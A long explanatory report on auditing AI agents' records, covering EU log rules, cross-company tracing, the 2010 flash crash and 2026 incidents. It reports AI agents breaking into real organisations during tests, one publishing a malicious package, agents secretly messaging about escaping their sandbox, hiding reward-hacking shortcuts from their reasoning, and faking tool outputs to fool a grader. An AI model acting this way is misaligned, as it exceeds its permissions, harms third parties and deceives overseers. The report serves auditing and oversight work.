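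The agent's reasoning could be very useful to an auditor. If the purchasing agent wrote "two orders of €40,000 will avoid the approval step", the auditor would know to look for other split orders. But the auditor could not rely on the agent to write that down. As described earlier, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes the results of a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, which means that it got a good score by exploiting a weakness in the task instead of solving it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

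| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model took without mentioning them, as a share of all shortcuts | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |

Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving, when it was probably taking more shortcuts. If the 26% rise means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, words about shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

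Google analysed a single small run that was not part of any released model, so the percentages may be very different elsewhere. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so an auditor who read its reasoning would have found most of them. But it left some out even at the start, so reasoning that mentioned no shortcut never proved that the model hadn't taken one.

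An auditor may not know how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet.

Written reasoning is therefore evidence about an agent's motive, but not proof of it. An admission deserves more weight than an innocent explanation. If the purchasing agent wrote that it split the order because the supplier could deliver only half at a time, the auditor should look for the supplier's message about deliveries. An order above €50,000 without a manager's approval breaks the manufacturer's rule whatever the agent's motive.

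The reasoning is still worth keeping, since it is cheap to store and nobody can recover it later if it is not saved. A developer that wants it to remain useful as evidence should avoid penalising what the model writes there. An auditor could check whether the developer's training process had access to the reasoning when it assigned rewards.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most explicit rules on keeping logs. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used to select job applicants or assess people's credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that buys bearings would probably not count as high-risk, so the manufacturer may have no duty under the Act to log the agent's actions.

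For systems that do count, the Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for ten years |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
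| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act describes the purpose of logs more than their contents. The logs must record events relevant to identifying risks and major changes to the system, and to monitoring it after its release. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, notes that the Act does not specify which data to record and leaves this to the provider's risk assessment. The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These fields include the start and end of each use, the database searched, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last is close to an approval field, which the Act does not require for other high-risk systems.

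*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that common logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures arise from unclear delegation or from people who did not exercise oversight. This reading is reasonable, since a log without approvals can hardly help anyone monitor human oversight. But Article 12 does not mention delegation, and a provider could argue for a narrower reading.

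Article 12 also does not require tamper-evident records. It mentions neither hashes nor signatures, and an ordinary database that an engineer can edit could satisfy its wording. A company could therefore comply at what Nian and colleagues call level 0. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems might lead a careful provider to protect the logs, but they set no specific rule for audit trails.

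The six-month minimum is short for an audit. Article 19, *Automatically Generated Logs*, says the period must suit the system's purpose, so some providers will have to keep logs for longer. But a provider that kept them for only six months would have no logs from the first half of a twelve-month audit period. Problems can also go unnoticed for longer than six months. Anthropic's missing filters were off for about eleven months, and the company could search the affected conversations only because it still had the transcripts. The Act requires providers to keep documents about how a system was supposed to work for ten years, but its minimum for logs of what the system did is six months.

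These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The logging and retention duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore put a hiring agent into service in November 2027 and have no duty under the Act to log its actions until it makes such a change. The amendments did not add a requirement for tamper-evident logs.

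### Standards for logging

Technical standards may eventually fill in some of what the Act omits. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets requirements for recording events in AI systems and a common model for the information. European standards bodies are drafting a second standard, prEN 18229-1. Both serve Article 12, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). In June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the earlier stage of public enquiry.

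A shared format would help auditors even if it required few fields, because they could use the same software to check records from different vendors. But the fields a company needs depend on its own rules, and no general standard can anticipate all of them. The manufacturer's €50,000 limit, for example, requires an approval field with an amount. A company can identify the fields it needs by listing its rules, writing down what someone would need to know to check each one, and comparing the result with a real log entry.

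There is wide agreement that agents should be auditable. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. According to the paper, the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity, and those for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

### Storage and privacy

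For a company like the manufacturer, storage is a small problem. Suppose the payment agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and each produces a transcript of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At about four bytes per token, the transcripts take up 0.4 gigabytes a day, or roughly 73 gigabytes in six months.

Software that saves the model's complete input at every step can make the total much larger, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation so far each time. If the agent takes 50 steps, the log will contain the earliest messages 50 times. The six-month total then rises to about 1.8 terabytes, which still fits on an ordinary hard drive. The software can avoid the repetition by storing each message once and referring to it by its hash. AI developers with millions of users have far more to store, so it may be sensible for them to keep full transcripts for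 a shorter time than the structured entries.

Privacy is a harder constraint. Full records of an agent's inputs may contain employees' names, customers' messages and sometimes passwords, so the audit trail can become a target for thieves. European data protection law also requires companies to limit the personal data they collect and keep, and it can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Nian and colleagues suggest remedies including selective recording, redaction and limits on who may read the records, but they have not shown which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

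Hash chains seem to make the conflict worse, because deleting a name from an old entry breaks the chain just as tampering does. One solution is to keep personal details in a separate file. The software combines each detail with a long random number, calculates a hash of the two, and puts only that hash in the chain. When the company has to delete the detail, it deletes the random number as well, and every link still matches. Without the random number, someone could calculate the hash of every employee's name and see which one matches.

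After the deletion, an auditor can still confirm that nobody has altered the rest of the record, but without the missing detail may again be unable to tell whether a rule was followed. For example, if the manufacturer deletes the name of the person who approved order 7731, the auditor cannot tell whether that person was a manager, unless the approval field also recorded the person's role and the largest order they had authority to approve.

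## Joining records across agents and companies

Every company can keep a complete record of its own agents and still leave an auditor unable to tell what the agents did together. Suppose the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent asks three suppliers to quote for bearings that normally cost about €40,000, and all three quotes come back above €47,000. The manufacturer's auditor wants to know why, and obtains one entry from each of the four companies' logs:

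| Log | Company's own reference | Time on the company's clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | Lead 5520 | 10:00:01 | Quoted €48,000 |
| Supplier B | Chat 88 | 10:00:02 | Quoted €47,500 |
| Manufacturer | Stock alert 131 | 10:00:04 | Sent supplier A's quote to supplier B and asked for a better price |
| Supplier C | Request 9 | 10:00:07 | Quoted €47,800 |

These entries are in the wrong order because supplier B's clock runs five seconds slow. Its agent quoted at 10:00:07, after the purchasing agent had passed on supplier A's price, and slightly undercut that price. In the order shown, supplier B's agent seems to have come within €500 of supplier A's price two seconds before anyone told it that price, as if the two had agreed on prices.

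The four companies also each use a different reference for the same purchase, so the auditor has to match the entries by goods and date, which is hard if the manufacturer buys bearings every day. No entry shows which message a quote was answering. The auditor was lucky to get the suppliers' logs at all, because an auditor hired by the manufacturer has no general right to see them. A supplier's log may contain the lowest price its agent is allowed to accept, which the supplier will not want a customer or competitor to see.

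### Ordering events without accurate clocks

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without relying on clocks in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). The method rests on the fact that nobody can receive a message before someone has sent it. Event a comes before event b, written a → b, in any of these cases:

- the same participant did a and then b
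- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b

To use this, the agents must attach an identifier to every message, and both sides must log it. If the purchasing agent labels its message to supplier B "m3", supplier B's log will show that m3 arrived and that supplier B's agent sent its quote afterwards. The auditor then knows the order, whatever the clocks showed. The identifier also reveals that supplier B's clock is slow, because its log records m3 arriving at 10:00:00, four seconds before the manufacturer's log records it being sent.

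Lamport also described a way to number the events. Each participant keeps a counter, adds one for every event and attaches the current number to each message. On receiving a message, it sets its counter to

max(own number, number on the message) + 1

| Events | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer asks all three suppliers for quotes | 1 |
| Supplier A receives the request, then quotes | 2, 3 |
| Manufacturer receives supplier A's quote, then forwards it to supplier B | 4, 5 |
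| Supplier B, which received the request at 2, receives the forwarded quote, then quotes | 6, 7 |
| Supplier C receives the request, then quotes | 2, 3 |

If a → b, then a always has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that a → b. Supplier C's quote has a lower number than the forwarded message, yet no chain of messages connects the two, so neither could have influenced the other through messages. To tell whether such a chain exists, the auditor needs the message identifiers, or a longer version of the counter that keeps a separate number for every participant.

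The established order of events shows only which events could have influenced others. Supplier B's agent might have received the forwarded price and ignored it. The messages also don't explain why supplier C quoted €47,800. Its agent may have read a public price list, or it may run on the same model as supplier A's agent and have reasoned the same way. Agents can also react to prices on a public board, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game. Software can track shared files and boards if it treats them as participants, giving each change an identifier and logging which agent read which version. That works for the manufacturer's own ledger, but probably not for someone else's website.

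The order of events can matter as much as the events themselves. The Singapore Consensus quotes OpenAI's advice to NIST that incidents may result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls" and not from a single failure. For example, a payment agent may correctly check a supplier's bank details before paying, but if the purchasing agent changes the details between those two steps, the payment goes to an unchecked account.

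### A proposed architecture for agents

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to link agents' records across companies. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted the draft, and the September 2026 version expires in March 2027. Even if the IETF publishes it, Kühlewind and Birkholz intend it to be informational rather than a standard.

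In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company's log may show that its agent made a valid booking. Without links between the logs, the user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

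Under the proposal, every participant keeps its own records. The user's software records requests and approvals, each agent records its actions and the tasks it hands over, and each outside service records the requests it receives. A bank's record of a payment would therefore not depend on what the payment agent reported. Participants also record every change to an agent's permissions, so an auditor can work out which were in force at any moment.

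To join these records, the agents pass some context along with every request. It includes a trace identifier for the whole task, a parent identifier for the event that led directly to this one, and the identities of the agent and of whoever it is acting for. Applied to the bearings, the records would look like this:

| Record | Made by | Event | Trace | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Manufacturer | Asked for quotes | T131 | None |
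| r2 | Supplier A | Quoted €48,000 | T131 | r1 |
| r3 | Manufacturer | Sent supplier A's quote to supplier B | T131 | r2 |
| r4 | Supplier B | Quoted €47,500 | T131 | r3 |
| r5 | Supplier C | Quoted €47,800 | T131 | r1 |

The auditor can now find every record of the purchase by its trace identifier and see that supplier B was answering the forwarded quote. But the sample records in the draft have room for only one parent each, which may be too few, because the purchasing agent relies on all three quotes when it chooses supplier B. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the sample formats placeholders, so a later version could allow several parents.

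The proposal also lets an outside party witness the records. A company registers a record with a transparency log, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and gets a receipt proving that the record existed in that form at that time. The company can register a hash instead of the record itself, so the witness doesn't need to see the contents. Like a hash sent to the auditor every night, a receipt does not show that the record is true. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow hardware attestation as evidence of which software produced a record.

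Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. If supplier B logs nothing, the manufacturer can still prove that it sent the forwarded quote, but not what supplier B's agent did with it. As with the group orders described earlier, even an accurate log may show only that the message reached supplier B's server, not that it was in the agent's context when the agent prepared its quote.

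The context that travels with a request links the records, but it could also show a supplier who else took part in the task and roughly how large the task is. A company could replace this context with a meaningless code before the request leaves its systems, or encrypt it so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Either would protect the manufacturer, but only someone who holds the key could then join the records.

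There is no agreement yet on who will develop a standard for joining these records. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) argues that existing logs and tracing systems cannot connect a user's intent to the resulting actions across companies. It asked the IETF in May 2026 for a session on forming a working group, and the IETF declined on 6 July.

### When nobody runs the whole system

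The Singapore Consensus assigns the job of keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that starts the agents, gives them tasks and passes messages between them. The rule works for the manufacturer's purchasing and payment agents, because one vendor hosts both and can give them shared identifiers.

But no such layer connects the manufacturer with its suppliers, so the rule makes nobody responsible for joining their records. All four companies can keep good logs that nobody joins. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents found and used one another's public messages, also without an orchestration layer for those exchanges. AISI could reconstruct the exchanges because it had run all the agents and held their transcripts. If four companies had run them, each might have held only its own agents' transcripts.

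An online marketplace could take on the role by requiring the agents to trade through its software. It would then hold every participant's prices, which would give it a lot of power and make it a target for thieves. A large buyer could instead write the requirements into its contracts, but a small buyer may lack the leverage. A regulator can impose them on everyone, as one did in securities trading.

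### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, computer programs from many firms were trading US shares and reacting to one another's orders within milliseconds. On the afternoon of 6 May, share indices already down more than 4% fell a further 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments before, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

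Two regulators investigated, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staff published preliminary findings within two weeks, but the full report on about half an hour of trading, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, did not appear until 30 September, nearly five months after the events. The work was difficult partly because the SEC had no single record of orders across the exchanges. In a fact sheet, the SEC (2026) describes analysis across markets at the time as slow and prone to error. Even with better records, the investigation would have taken time, because the staff also had to interview traders and work out what the data meant.

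The staff traced the crash to a mutual fund company that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster. The fall in futures spread to shares, and prices began to recover after the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

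On this account, the crash was emergent behaviour. The fund's own log would have shown a program running as configured, and the feedback appears only in the combined record.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the explanation. It replied that the fund's orders made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that more than half of them went through while prices were rising. In 2015, the CFTC and US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing huge sell orders with the intent to cancel them. The CFTC estimated that these orders put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market for more than two hours. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders, but the plea did not settle how much the orders contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017)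 found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

This disagreement arose even though the futures exchange had detailed records of every E-mini trade. A joined record can show what happened and in what order. To determine what caused the crash, an investigator also has to judge what would have happened without the fund's program or without Sarao's orders, which logs can't show. An auditor who asks why three sales agents all quoted a high price will face the same difficulty.

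### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. According to the securities industry association SIFMA (2026), the system was finished almost 14 years after the proposal.

Brokers and exchanges report every order for US shares and listed options to the CAT, including when they received, routed, changed, cancelled or executed it. The database thus includes orders that never led to a trade, which investigators need in cases like Sarao's. When a broker routes an order to an exchange, both report the handover, and the CAT matches the two reports and links all the order's records under one identifier. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, by contrast, the request itself carries a shared identifier. The CAT's method lets firms keep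 their own order numbers, but someone has to run the central database and follow up on reports that do not match.

Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, or within one second for orders that people handle manually. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds without breaking the rule. At the pace of those 14 seconds in 2010, high-frequency traders would have traded about 190 contracts in 100 milliseconds. Even with strict clock rules, the CAT needs the links between reports to put events in order.

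The CAT would still have missed the start of the 2010 crash as the official report describes it. It does not cover futures, which the CFTC regulates, because the SEC could set requirements only within its own authority. It would therefore contain neither the mutual fund's 75,000 contracts nor Sarao's orders, even though the crash spread from futures to stocks within minutes.

The system has also been expensive. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* gives these annual operating costs:

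| | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate in 2016 | $55.8 million |
| 2025 | More than $248 million |
| Budget for 2026 | About $156 million |

The SEC attributes the overrun partly to trading volumes that were much higher than it expected. FINRA (2026), the industry body that supervises brokers, blames many of the costs on design choices that the SEC wrote into the rule. FINRA still considers the CAT essential to overseeing the markets and wants it to cover every place where the securities trade.

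Other critics object to the government holding a record of what millions of people buy and sell. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) lists civil liberties, privacy and cybersecurity among the reasons for a review. In February 2025, the SEC had already stopped requiring firms to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. SIFMA proposes a secure system through which regulators would request the identity behind an account only after its trading raised a concern. Such a system would resemble the codes that Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest for agents, since records of conduct could be joined without revealing who everyone is.

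The CAT is operating in 2026, but its future is unsettled. A federal appeals court struck down its funding arrangements in July 2025 but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the court did so mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. In March 2026, the SEC adopted a two-year replacement that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or association, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities are challenging the new model too, and SIFMA supports them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

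In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and pay for it with money from Congress. The proposal would rescind the 2012 rule, but Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would still submit substantially the same data. Firms would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and throughout the day, and keep the results for three years. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

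### What carries over to agents

The CAT shows that competing companies can contribute to one joined record, and that two reports of the same handover are more useful than one. Some of the technical work should be easier for agents' records than for trading records. A language model often takes seconds to respond, so clocks that agree to within a second would often be good enough, and message identifiers could establish the order of events that are closer together. An agent's transcript also includes its instructions and often its written reasoning, which the CAT lacks. The record of an order, for example, does not show that the program placing it was set to sell regardless of price.

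The SEC had advantages, however, that nobody has for agents in general:

| | Securities trading | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Registered brokers and exchanges | Any company can start an agent, and some agents exist only briefly |
| Messages | Orders with fixed fields | Often free text, in many formats |
| Access to records | The SEC can compel firms to report | Usually depends on a contract or a court |

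Some of these gaps may narrow. The Singapore Consensus reports that China's internet regulator has called for a central platform for registering agents, where others could look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, so a site can check where they came from. The IETF (2026) held a session in July on forming a working group for agent communication protocols. A common protocol could specify where identifiers go in a message, even if the rest remained free text.

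The power to compel records is harder to replace. Even with that power, the SEC needed 14 years and is still in court over who should pay. A database of everything agents do would also be far more intrusive than a database of share orders, because agents handle people's emails, medical appointments and private documents.

The manufacturer could get much of the benefit with a narrower agreement. Its contracts could require each supplier's agent to return the purchase's identifier with every message, and require both companies to log every message sent and received. Each company would keep its own records and send a daily hash of them to an outside witness. After a dispute, an auditor acceptable to both sides could read the relevant entries without showing the manufacturer a supplier's lowest price. This arrangement would have cleared up the suspicion about supplier B within an hour or so.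 It might not explain supplier C's price if the agent took it from a website not bound by any contract.

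## Finding failures in the records: the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had kept transcripts of the runs, but weeks or months passed before anyone understood what was in them. Both have since published detailed accounts.

### The runs missing from Anthropic's search

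On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review that this disclosure prompted. Staff began searching old test transcripts on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each one, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems while trying to solve a hacking exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

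The exercises should have had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built them, knew that a configuration mistake had left it on.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, they found another set of runs with internet access. One contained a fourth incident. In January, about seven months earlier, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system and read someone's personal information. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic explains that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

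In auditing terms, the first population was incomplete. Even a perfect reading of all 141,006 transcripts would have missed the January incident, because it was not among them. Accountants test whether a list is complete by starting from a separate source. For a list of purchases, they can pick delivery notes from the warehouse and look for each one on the list. For AI tests, the separate source could be the network logs, which show which machines contacted outside addresses, regardless of how people believed those machines were configured. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

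Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. An automated filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the July review provided, but the search did not cover every evaluation, and its result does not rule out milder incidents.

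### Trusting the model's explanation

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the transcripts meant. In July, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on a public software registry, where fifteen real systems installed it. To test the model's explanation, researchers showed each tool call result from the transcript, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%.

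The researchers also restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before, so its stated belief did little to explain its actions. It abandoned its original route only when the tool's output included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

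This does not show that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it considers reruns harder to interpret than a plain reading of the transcript. But the reruns do show why an auditor should check an agent's innocent explanation against its actions before accepting it. METR's investigation covers all four incidents and has an initial term of eight weeks. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

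### The warnings at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face had been leaving one another messages, although most of them should have been working in isolation. Early press reports differed on how long this went unnoticed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not notice for weeks, while Fortune (2026) said the agents had passed notes for months before the attack. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives a more complicated sequence:

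| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message in a shared store of software packages | None known |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
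| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI takes the store offline and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board | None known |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None until Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads to an investigation | OpenAI stops the tests and links them to the break-in |

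It therefore took about two weeks for someone at OpenAI to see the messages, and ten weeks for the company to connect its agents with the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or its significance. The rebuild happened to wipe the messages, but OpenAI had preserved the old store's contents.

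Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June. An ordinary test of that control might well have found no exception, because the tool raised an alert, responders investigated it and correctly identified the source, and somebody made a decision. To find the weakness, an auditor would have had to ask whether the decision was sound and whether the people making it knew what another team had seen in May.

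Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently. It reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI and Hugging Face then linked their investigations by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation.

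OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already knew about this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar one. A change to the response rules may matter more. On 27 June, the test kept running because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and they should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

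Outsiders found another set of messages. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages to a German wiki over six weeks, using 3,700 names. In a timeline of the posts, the blogger Simon Willison notes that, apart from a last burst in early July, activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew about the messages more than two months before the researchers published their findings on 4 September. The agents could also have stopped because their test ended. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about the messages for weeks.

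### How to read millions of transcripts

Companies usually read large collections of transcripts in stages. A filter that needs little computing power searches for words or patterns, an AI model reviews what the filter selects, and people read some of what the model flags. People cannot read much more than that. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter selected would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work.

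Even an accurate AI reviewer produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a vendor that hosts payment agents for many companies has a million transcripts, of which 100 contain a serious failure. Its AI reviewer catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts. A second reviewer, with the same accuracy, then checks everything the first one flagged. All these numbers are invented:

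| Stage | Transcripts with a failure | Clean transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first reviewer | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Flagged by both reviewers | 81 | 100 | 181 |

Only one flag in 112 is correct after the first review. The second review raises that to almost half and leaves 181 transcripts, which a person can read in a few days. But the two reviewers together miss 19 failures. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If both run on the same model, the second may repeat many of the first one's errors.

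The vendor could ask people to check a random sample of the 989,911 transcripts that the first reviewer passed as clean. Ten of those transcripts contain a failure, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. If people find no failures in the sample, the formula given earlier gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which would allow almost 3,000 missed failures.

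Auditors can better measure what a reviewer misses by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. Anthropic's wider scan passed a small test of this kind when it found the four known incidents again. But a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. The scan's designers also knew about the four incidents. Planted failures can only resemble those that somebody has already thought of.

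The agent's own reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation because the model had repeated it so often. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

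But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss failures. In another of the incidents, an internal research model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had attacked a real company. The monitor flagged this incident when the reasoning was included, but not when it was removed. An auditor could therefore ask for two reviews of each transcript, one with the reasoning and one without, and look at anything that either flags. That would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

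People also make mistakes when they review flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, some of which rewarded cheating. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. This mistake is easy to make when most flags are false. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing them.

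Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had finished. The three incidents it found in July came from six runs. A random sample of 10% of the runs would have had a 53% chance of missing all six. Sampling works for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but it is a poor way to find a handful of serious incidents.

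### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of those took part in the attack.

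The researchers faced the same problem of completeness as Anthropic. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds activity the company already knows to look for. On a later visit, the researchers received 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search for any use of the message board.

They then tested whether this larger collection was complete, much as an accountant would, by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The test could not detect agents that communicated only by other routes, although the researchers found signs of only a little such traffic. Many transcripts also had gaps, partly because the agents' virtual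 computers had restarted and erased recent history.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked the recorded result of at least one tool call. For example, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they expected to read their transcripts. All the fakes that the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful one would be much harder to spot. A transcript therefore needs protection from the agent as well as from the company's engineers, for instance through a separate log kept by the system that receives each command.

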